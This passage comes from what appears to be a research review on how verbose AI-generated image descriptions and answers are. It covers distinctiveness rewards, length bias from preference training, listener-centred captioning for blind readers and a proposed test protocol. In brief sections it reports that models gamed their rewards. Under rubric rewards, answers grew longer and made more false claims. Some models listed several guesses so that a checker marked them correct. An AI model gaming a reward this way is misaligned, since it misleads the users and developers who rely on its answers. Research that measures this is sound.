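These word counts don't separate useful information from padding. Kapur and colleagues separated the two using 5,000 photographs from COCO. For each photograph, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write two longer versions of a human caption: a padded version that said the same thing in more words, and a dense version that combined the details from all five human captions. They also had the model describe each photograph freely.

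Thirty people saw photographs with pairs of descriptions and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They preferred the dense descriptions to the original captions and to padded descriptions of the same length as the dense ones, so they were not simply choosing longer text. But they could see the photograph and didn't need the description for a task, so their choices don't show how much detail someone would want if they couldn't see it or were in a hurry.

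To measure specificity, the researchers used CLIP to score each description against its own photograph and the 4,999 others, then recorded where its own photograph ranked. Ranking first means no other photograph scored higher. They repeated this with smaller random sets of distractor photographs.

| Description | Mean rank, 10 distractors | Mean rank, 100 distractors | Mean rank, 4,999 distractors |
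|---|---|---|---|
| Free description by GPT-4o-mini | 1.01 | 1.14 | 7.9 |
| Dense version | 1.02 | 1.22 | 12.2 |
| Human caption | 1.05 | 1.52 | 26.8 |
| Padded version | 1.07 | 1.67 | 34.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's free descriptions were longer than the dense versions but also more specific, so the extra words were not all padding. On average, only about one random photograph in 200 fitted the human caption better than the target did. With ten random distractors, the target therefore ranked first almost every time with the short human caption, and the long description could add very little. The extra specificity matters for someone searching thousands of photographs or choosing among similar ones.

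Kapur and colleagues then tried three ways of shortening GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. Asking it to "be as concise as possible" improved the target's average rank by about two places, so some of the words it normally wrote were not helping to identify the photograph. With a 200-character limit, the target ranked about ten places lower than it did with concise descriptions of matched length. The researchers suggest that a hard limit can cut text off arbitrarily, while a request for concision lets the model select the most important details. The third method limited each description to the average length of that photograph's human captions. Longer human captions tended to be more specific, but even under this limit, GPT-4o-mini's longer descriptions did not.

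In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the brief instruction had the opposite effect on GPT-4o, making targets harder to find. The tasks probably explain the difference. Ma and colleagues' listeners often had to choose among similar objects in one photograph, which takes precise detail. Kapur and colleagues used CLIP to compare whole photographs that mostly had little in common. They also had to leave out long descriptions because CLIP accepts only 77 tokens.

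A maximally distinctive description risks becoming an unreadable list. Kapur and colleagues also point out that their measure ignores relevance. Mentioning a house with a red roof in the background might score higher than mentioning a person with a hat in the foreground, because fewer photographs contain such a house. A distinctiveness reward that uses CLIP would rank the two the same way.

### Answering a simple question

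Text assistants also have to decide how much to say, though they usually have no target to identify. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The answer "no" is complete, but a helpful barista would also mention the iced coffee, and probably not the wine.

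The researchers gave people and language models short stories of this kind. In their second experiment, each list of options appeared in two stories where the customer had different purposes, so the most helpful alternative changed. Only 8% of people's answers offered no alternative and only 3% listed every option, whereas GPT-3 listed every option 42% of the time. People were therefore overinformative in the narrow sense too, but they chose the extra information to suit the customer.

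GPT-3 answered selectively when its prompt included one example of a good answer. It then never listed every option, and it named the best one more often than people did. Explaining why some options are more relevant, without giving a sample answer, barely helped, since GPT-3 still listed every option 39% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may be more selective partly because typing takes effort, and that penalizing length might make models behave more like people.

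A follow-up paper, *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025), reports another way to get selective answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied parts of an RSA model that infers what the customer wants and then favours answers that serve that purpose. Two versions of this combination came closest to the human pattern, in which 52% of answers named only the best alternative and 10% listed everything. GPT-4o-mini matched people less well when it did all the reasoning from one prompt. Thinking about the customer's purpose can therefore improve the choice of information even without a penalty on extra words, since the RSA model had none.

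*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, the broadest test of how much newer assistants say. It contains 304 prompts that need only a short reply: unclear messages such as "help", simple factual questions and requests for one line of code. Each prompt comes with a minimal answer, and the score is the number of characters a model writes beyond that answer's length. The researchers took the median score for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

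GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of 76 models, averaging 23 excess characters, while GPT-5.2 averaged 87. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer to a question about the largest planet in the solar system was just the planet's name. The answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also included its diameter and other facts.

Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21. Date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance, so the results don't establish that assistants are getting steadily wordier. The same model can also be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast typically wrote 1.5 excess characters on coding requests and 153.5 on factual questions.

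YapBench is also a strict test. GPT-5.2's median excess on factual questions was 49.5 characters, and answering "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." instead of "Jupiter" adds 43. Few people would find a one-sentence answer like that excessive. Its median excess of 190 characters on unclear messages is a better sign of a problem, since a short request for clarification would have been enough. No people answered the same prompts for comparison, and people often say more than the minimum too.

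When people want advice, it is even harder to say how long a reply should be. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a topic with one of three assistants. The median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. Reply length can differ more than twofold between released assistants in similar conversations, but we can't tell from these figures which length served people best.

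### Preference training as a rival cause

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains to score highly with the reward model. If $R(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

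$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}}$$

Preference training looks much like a distinctiveness reward, but it compares several answers to one request, while a distinctiveness reward compares how well one description fits several items. Raters in preference training only have to judge which answer seems better, without working out what an answer refers to.

A distinctiveness reward gives no credit for padding, but preference training does if the padding makes the answer look more thorough to raters or if the reward model has learned to associate length with quality.

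Even a mild preference for longer answers can have a large effect on training. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, the reward model should score the longer one about 0.49 higher. With a penalty weight of 0.04 for drifting from the starting model, the odds of the longer answer at the training optimum are $\exp(0.49/0.04)$, or roughly 200,000, times their starting value. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but the reward still pushes the model strongly toward longer answers.

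*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 7-billion-parameter models and the same penalty weight. Preference training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Improvement between answers of similar length accounted for only 2% of the total gain on general questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions.

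They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On general questions, a simulated judge preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary preference training. In conversations, the length-only reward did slightly better, with 64% compared with 63%. The judge was built from OpenAI models and may have favoured longer answers.

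Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. Raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward models' scores rose strongly with length. Tripling the penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the average answer on general questions from 230 tokens to 120, which was still longer than before training.

Not all newer reward models favour longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models with school maths problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a right one. The right answer was either concise, at about 171 words, or padded to about 477. A model without a length bias would pick the right answer equally often in both versions. An older model favoured the padded answers, but several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. The newer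 models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks in each answer, can also make answers longer. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. During training, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness or leaving things out fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more false claims. The paper describes this as a correlation, not proof that the rubrics caused the change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that, among answers to the same prompt, longer ones met more of the criteria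 for containing something but did no better on the others. These rubrics work much like the completeness rewards for captions, which also need no distractors.

### What outputs can't reveal about their cause

A released model's output depends on its training examples, several rounds of reward training, its settings and the prompt. Someone who sees only the finished model can count its unnecessary words but can't tell which of these factors produced them. For proprietary models, even the assumption that nobody used a distinctiveness reward is hard to check.

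Under the default instruction, 93.0% of MiniCPM-V's words were irrelevant, compared with 92.8% for XComposer and 91.9% for LLaVA-13B. Ma and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters, made MiniCPM-V wordy. The other two models learned only by imitating examples, so preference training is not necessary for a model to be this wordy. It may still have contributed in MiniCPM-V, since the three models also differ in their data and design.

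Fixing overlong descriptions doesn't show what caused them. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 doesn't shorten its descriptions because current assistant training rewards success but doesn't penalize length. They cite Vaduguru and colleagues, whose speaker model shortened its messages once training took length into account. That model started from a version of Gemma that had no assistant training, so the experiment can't show how assistant training affects length.

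The content of the extra words is better evidence against a distinctiveness reward than for one. Such a reward would give almost no credit for remarks about what fire trucks are for, so those remarks probably come from something else. Extra details that narrow down the target are ambiguous, because imitation, preference training and rubrics could also encourage them.

A controlled experiment needs to start from one model and change only the reward. Wright and Suhr did this with Molmo, and their word counts allow a rough estimate of how much extra length came from the reward. After training with the outcome reward and the ordinary listener, Molmo's descriptions were much longer than people's, but about four-fifths of that gap existed before any training with the reward.

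## How to put the listener's needs into the reward

A plain distinctiveness reward doesn't account for what the reader wants to know, who the reader is or how long each word takes to read. A designer can add all three. The choice of alternatives determines what a description has to rule out, the choice of listener determines who judges it, and a penalty on each word determines when it should stop.

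### Grouping the alternatives around a question

An ordinary contrast set treats confusing the target with any distractor as a mistake, but some of these mistakes often don't matter to readers. Someone who asks what colour a bird's wings are doesn't need a caption that separates one brown-winged bird from all the others.

In *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning*, Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020) group together images that give the same answer to the reader's question. They call the question, represented by these groups, an issue. The caption then has to lead a listener to the right group instead of the right image. In one of their examples, if a newspaper's caption for a photograph of a sports event identifies a player and also comments on the player's ethnicity, readers may conclude that the newspaper thought ethnicity was relevant.

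Let $C$ be the group that contains the target, and let $L(i \mid u)$ be the probability that the listener gives image $i$ after reading caption $u$. The first part of the caption's utility is

$$U_1(u) = \ln \sum_{i \in C} L(i \mid u)$$

If every image has a group to itself, this is the ordinary distinctiveness reward. With larger groups, a caption loses nothing by leaving the members of the target's group indistinguishable, but it also loses nothing by telling them apart. Nie and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the listener's probabilities within the group, which is higher when the caption fits all the members equally well:

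$$U_2(u) = -\sum_{i \in C} L(i \mid u) \ln L(i \mid u)$$

The speaker chooses captions with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha\,[(1-\beta)\,U_1(u) + \beta\,U_2(u)] + \ln S_0(u)\big)$$

where $S_0(u)$ is an ordinary captioner's probability of writing $u$, $\alpha$ sets the influence of the two utilities, and $\beta$ divides that influence between them.

A small example has four images: a small red square (the target), a large red square, a small blue square and a large blue square. The reader wants to know the colour, so the two red squares form the target's group. The listener treats words as either true or false.

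| Caption | Ordinary distinctiveness reward | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Combined, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "square" | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| "small square" | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| "red square" | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| "small red square" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary reward scores "small red square" highest. $U_1$ alone scores it the same as "red square", and adding $U_2$ puts "red square" ahead. If the reader asks about size instead, the groups change and "small square" comes out ahead by the same margin. The weight on $U_2$, $\beta$, needs some care because above 0.5 the uninformative "square" scores higher than "small red square", which does answer the question.

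Nie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with questions about features such as wing colour and bill length. People read a caption without seeing the picture and tried to answer one question from it. They could answer it from 20.9% of the ordinary captioner's captions and 24.5% of captions designed to single out the target image. The figure rose to 42.1% for captions designed to single out the right group of images. Adding the entropy term raised it to 44.0%, but with 273 answers per method, that difference is too small to mean much. Tailoring captions to the question therefore helped far more than making them distinctive, although more than half of the tailored captions still failed to answer it.

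The evidence that the method removes surplus detail is weaker. Grouping raised the score on an automatic measure of how well captions avoided answering other questions from 10.5 to 18.7, but adding the entropy term, which was supposed to help with this, lowered it to 16.6. When the researchers tried everyday photographs, one caption written for a question about toilets also mentioned a tub.

The method works at generation time, but a training reward could use $U_1$ in place of the usual logarithm. The captioner would then need the question as input. Otherwise it would learn to mention everything, as it can under the question-answering rewards for complete captions.

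When the user's question is unknown, questions people asked in the past can partly replace it. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses questions blind and low-vision people previously asked to guide new descriptions. In 14 of 92 cases, the guided description answered the user's real question, which the model hadn't seen, and the unguided description didn't. Human labelers preferred the guided version in 54.3% of comparisons and the unguided one in 20.7%. They often preferred the guided version because it focused on critical details, such as a food's expiry date. They tended to prefer the unguided version when the user needed a broader view of the scene.

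### Who the description is for

A detail that is unnecessary for one reader can be essential for another. In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that each had a visible caption to accompany the image and an alt-text description to replace it. The caption of a photograph in the article on bananas explains that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety. The description mentions a grocery store and several bunches of bananas, which would tell a sighted reader almost nothing new.

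In a preregistered experiment, 277 people saw images beside human-written descriptions or captions, or models' imitations of them. They rated how well the text would help someone imagine the picture and how much information it added that the picture couldn't convey. Descriptions scored higher on the first question and captions on the second, whether people or models had written them. A reward can't separate helpful visual detail from surplus unless it specifies what the text is for.

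Even among descriptions that replace an image, the surrounding text affects which details matter. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) give the example of a park with a gazebo in the middle and a sculpture in front. A description of the gazebo's roof is useful in an article about gazebos and nearly useless in one about sculpture. CLIP receives only the image and the description, so it would give the description the same score in both articles.

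Sixteen blind and low-vision people rated 68 such descriptions within Wikipedia articles. The relevance of the details to the article predicted their overall ratings about as strongly as how well they could imagine the picture. The blind and low-vision raters also tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted raters did not. Many guidelines for image descriptions recommend brevity, so writers may be underestimating how much detail these readers want. But this is only a correlation, since nobody compared longer and shorter versions of the same description. The descriptions also averaged just 25 words, so the result doesn't show that these readers would welcome a caption of several hundred words.

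Newer studies suggest that the right amount of detail depends on the task. *SceneScout* (2025) reports that blind users preferred short or medium descriptions when previewing a route, and medium or long ones when exploring a place virtually. They wanted to adjust the length based on how much time they had and how well they knew the area. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) compared professionals' concise audio descriptions of videos with more exhaustive automatic ones. Seven blind or low-vision people preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons, close to an even split. They liked the exhaustive version more for travel, nature and instructional videos, where they wanted to hear about the objects and on-screen text.

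Letting readers ask for more when they want it still requires effort from them. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study, one participant kept asking about the proportions of a mug's handle. Many others avoided follow-up questions because they took too long or because speaking to a phone in public was awkward. A missing detail can therefore take up more of a user's time than an extra one.

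The order of the details also matters. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), Kim, An and colleagues asked six blind and low-vision people to judge descriptions of street scenes. The participants strongly preferred a brief overview followed by specifics, wanted directions and distances in metres or steps, and disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars. When the researchers added further details, preferences were mixed. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports a similar preference for an overview first among blind readers of scientific charts, who often found added background the least useful part. This is compatible with the Wikipedia results, because an article can help a writer decide which visible details to mention without supplying facts to add.

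A good description can be excessive if it comes at the wrong time. *TouchScribe* (2026) presents a system that describes objects as a blind person handles them. Users rated its descriptions as highly complete, but one complained of hearing "more than what I needed to know at that moment." A reward for completeness would have missed that problem. *Less Redundancy* (2025) addresses timing in a walking assistant for blind people. Its designers rewarded concise output and added a component that assesses the surroundings so that the assistant repeats itself less as the person walks.

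Most of these studies are small, and they more often measure which descriptions people prefer than what people can do with them. Still, they show that no single target length suits all blind readers, so none suits all readers.

A listener model also needs the same view of the scene as the eventual reader. Wright and Suhr marked each target with a red box that only the speaker could see, and Molmo often mentioned the box anyway. One trained speaker described a bowl as "highlighted by a red box", which was useless to human listeners, who saw no box.

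### Putting a price on words

The simplest way to account for the reader's effort is to subtract a fixed price for each word:

$$\text{score} = \text{success} - p \times \text{words}$$

Success here is measured in percentage points, so a per-word penalty of 0.5 means that a word has to raise success by at least half a point to be worth including. The table applies three penalties to results with human listeners from Wright and Suhr's reference-game experiment.

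| Speaker | Success | Words | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.75 | Score at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, ordinary listener | 86.0% | 18.1 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 67.9 |
| Any hit, gaze listener | 80.0% | 9.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| Shaping, gaze listener | 75.5% | 4.0 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 89.1 |

To find the price at which two speakers tie, divide the difference in success by the difference in length. The 18-word speaker gains 6.0 points over the 9.5-word speaker by using 8.6 more words, so it wins below about 0.70 points per word. The 9.5-word speaker gains 4.5 points over the four-word speaker for 5.5 more words, so it wins from there up to about 0.82. Above that, the four-word speaker is the best of the three. (A fourth speaker, which averaged two words and 66.8% success, overtakes it only above 4.35.)

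The middle range is so narrow that a designer who prefers the medium-length speaker would have to set the length penalty almost exactly right. A small error would favour descriptions about twice as long or less than half as long. The range may also not be real. If each success rate is based on 800 independent descriptions, the standard error is about 0.2 for the lower threshold and about 0.4 for the upper one, so another sample could easily eliminate the range or make it several times wider.

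How much a word helps also depends on the scene. When the target was the only prominent object, the 18-word speaker scored 1.7 points higher than the four-word speaker, or 0.11 per extra word. With similar objects in view, the gain was 10.3 points, or 0.70 per extra word. With a penalty of 0.3 points per word, a good speaker would therefore be brief when the target stands out and detailed when similar objects are in view. A fixed penalty can reward that flexibility, but only if training includes both kinds of scene and the speaker can tell them apart.

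These calculations don't provide a basis for setting the penalty per word. One option is to penalize the listener's time instead. On average, people took 8.79 seconds to find the target with the 18-word speaker, 7.04 with the 9.5-word speaker and 5.13 with the four-word speaker. The 18-word speaker now earns the highest reward if each second subtracts less than about 2.9 points of success, and the four-word speaker does if each second subtracts between about 2.9 and 7.6 points. The 9.5-word speaker never earns the highest reward.

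Counting words and counting seconds give different results partly because people often clicked before the speech ended. They did so in 41% of trials with the 18-word speaker, compared with 21% and 6% for the other two. Going from four words to 9.5 added about 0.35 seconds per word, while going from 9.5 to 18.1 added only 0.20. A per-word penalty counts every word, including those the listener didn't wait to hear.

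Penalizing time also lets a designer set the weight by deciding how many lost seconds are as bad for the listener as one failure. With a penalty of 2.9 points per second, a failure is as bad as losing about 35 seconds. The 18-word speaker is better when a wrong identification would be worse for the listener than that, as it might be with a medicine bottle, and the four-word speaker is better when a mistake only means another glance. But Wright and Suhr's times include only cases in which people found the target, so a penalty based on them leaves out the time people wasted on descriptions that failed.

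The exact weight on length matters less when the speaker is better. Wright and Suhr added a length penalty to the outcome reward. If that penalty lowered human listeners' success as little as it lowered a machine listener's, the resulting speaker would reach about 85% success with 9.5 words. It would then beat every speaker in the table except humans at any weight from 0.1 to about 1.7.

### Ranking descriptions instead of pricing words

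Another option is to avoid setting a length penalty. Vaduguru and colleagues trained their speaker to prefer the shortest description that led the listener to the right picture. They didn't combine success and length into a single score because there are many ways to do so, and some are hard to optimise.

The rule can favour ambiguity, even though it appears to put success first. Suppose a long description always succeeds and a short one succeeds in a share $s$ of games. Training favours the short one for its brevity when both succeed and the long one when the short one fails, so it favours the short one overall whenever $s$ is above one half. For example, a short phrase that fails 45% of the time would beat a longer one that never fails.

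Requiring a description to succeed with several independent listeners reduces the problem. With three listeners, the short description needs a success rate of about 79% with each to score higher, and with ten it needs about 93%. Vaduguru and colleagues used only one listener, and success with people still rose. But their game was forgiving because it showed listeners the right picture after every guess, so they could learn what an ambiguous phrase meant before it came up again.

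Training that rewards brevity can also make descriptions too short. Wright and Suhr trained a speaker whose reward depended only on the number of words up to the gaze listener's first hit. When they removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the speaker's descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. Its reward on held-out pictures rose, but its results in the final evaluation got worse.

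Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, apply a ranking to a system that answers blind people's questions about video from a body-worn or hand-held camera. A model checks whether each answer is correct and gives it a quality score $S$ from 0 to 5. With $C = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

$$R = 2C + \frac{S}{5}$$

A correct answer gets a reward of between 2 and 3 and an incorrect one at most 1, so brevity can't make up for a wrong answer. The quality score covers sufficiency, concision, directions, distances, safety and the absence of invented details. These criteria closely match those Kim and colleagues developed after consulting their six participants. Li and colleagues summarise the aim as "minimum sufficient assistance", which is close to Grice's two maxims of quantity combined.

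Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the full system shortened answers by 50.8% with one base model and 37.8% with another. Accuracy rose slightly with the first and by about four points with the second. With a third base model, accuracy also rose by about four points, but length didn't change. These results can't be credited to the reward alone, because the system also used different instructions for different kinds of question. Adding the reward stage to the rest of the system raised accuracy by less than a point in each case, and Li and colleagues don't report its separate effect on length. A model graded the final answers, so blind users haven't yet confirmed that the shorter ones help them more.

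The system exposes a weakness in simple measures of success. When asked how to open something, some untrained models suggested both pressing a button and pulling a handle, and the checker marked such answers correct because one of the guesses was right. A listener in a reference game has to choose one item, but a checker that only looks for the right answer somewhere in the text rewards a speaker for listing every possibility.

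### Omissions that the reader can't detect

A wrong click in a reference game shows that the description failed, but someone who reads a description in place of a picture may never find out what is missing. *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026) reports that AI descriptions of a multi-part figure covered only some of its panels, and a blind scientist concluded that the figure had fewer parts than it did. Other blind and low-vision participants found dense descriptions hard to follow, so describing every panel in full would have created a different problem.

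An overview could solve both problems in one sentence. Saying that the figure has six panels and that the description covers two of them prevents the false belief and tells the reader what to ask for. A reward could encourage this by checking what readers believe about the whole picture and whether they can answer the main question. It could also penalize the time until readers have what they need, rather than total length, since someone who can stop listening loses little from later details.

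Hard length limits are a poor substitute for rewarding what the listener needs, because they control how many words the speaker drops but not which ones. The 200-character limit that Kapur and colleagues tried worked less well than a request for concision. BalCapRL's length gate is more flexible but no better matched to the listener's needs. In Wright and Suhr's scenes, a four-word limit would probably do little harm when one object is prominent but considerable harm when several are similar.

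### A test protocol

These failures suggest how to test whether a reward has produced useful detail or only more of it.

1. Recruit people who resemble the intended readers and give them only what those readers will have. For alt text, that means blind and low-vision people who can't see the picture and have a task to do with the description. Include some clear human-written descriptions as a check on attention. Wright and Suhr put five in each session of up to 40 trials and discarded the data of anyone who missed more than one.
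2. Test each target in several contrast sets: with unrelated items, with close look-alikes, and with small and large numbers of distractors. In Kapur and colleagues' test with CLIP, the size of the set didn't change the order of the four kinds of description, but the gap between the best and worst grew from 0.016 places with three distractors to 26 with 4,999. Small sets may therefore be enough to rank speakers, but they can't show how much the extra detail is worth to someone searching a large collection.
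3. Record success and time together. Start the clock when the description starts, include failed attempts, and let people report that several items match or that they can't find the target. Otherwise lucky guesses will make ambiguous descriptions look efficient.
4. Find unneeded words by removing one detail at a time and testing each shortened version on new listeners. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes roughly 290 answers per version, but detecting a drop from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500, so small effects require pooling many descriptions.
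5. Ask some listeners what else they now believe about the scene, such as how many bananas or panels it contains. This can catch both a redundant word that misleads and an omission that goes unnoticed.
6. Run the same test on the model before reward training and on descriptions by people who know the purpose and the distractors. Keep the listener model that supplied the reward out of the final scoring, and report success, words and seconds separately for each kind of scene, so that designers can apply a price that suits their own readers.
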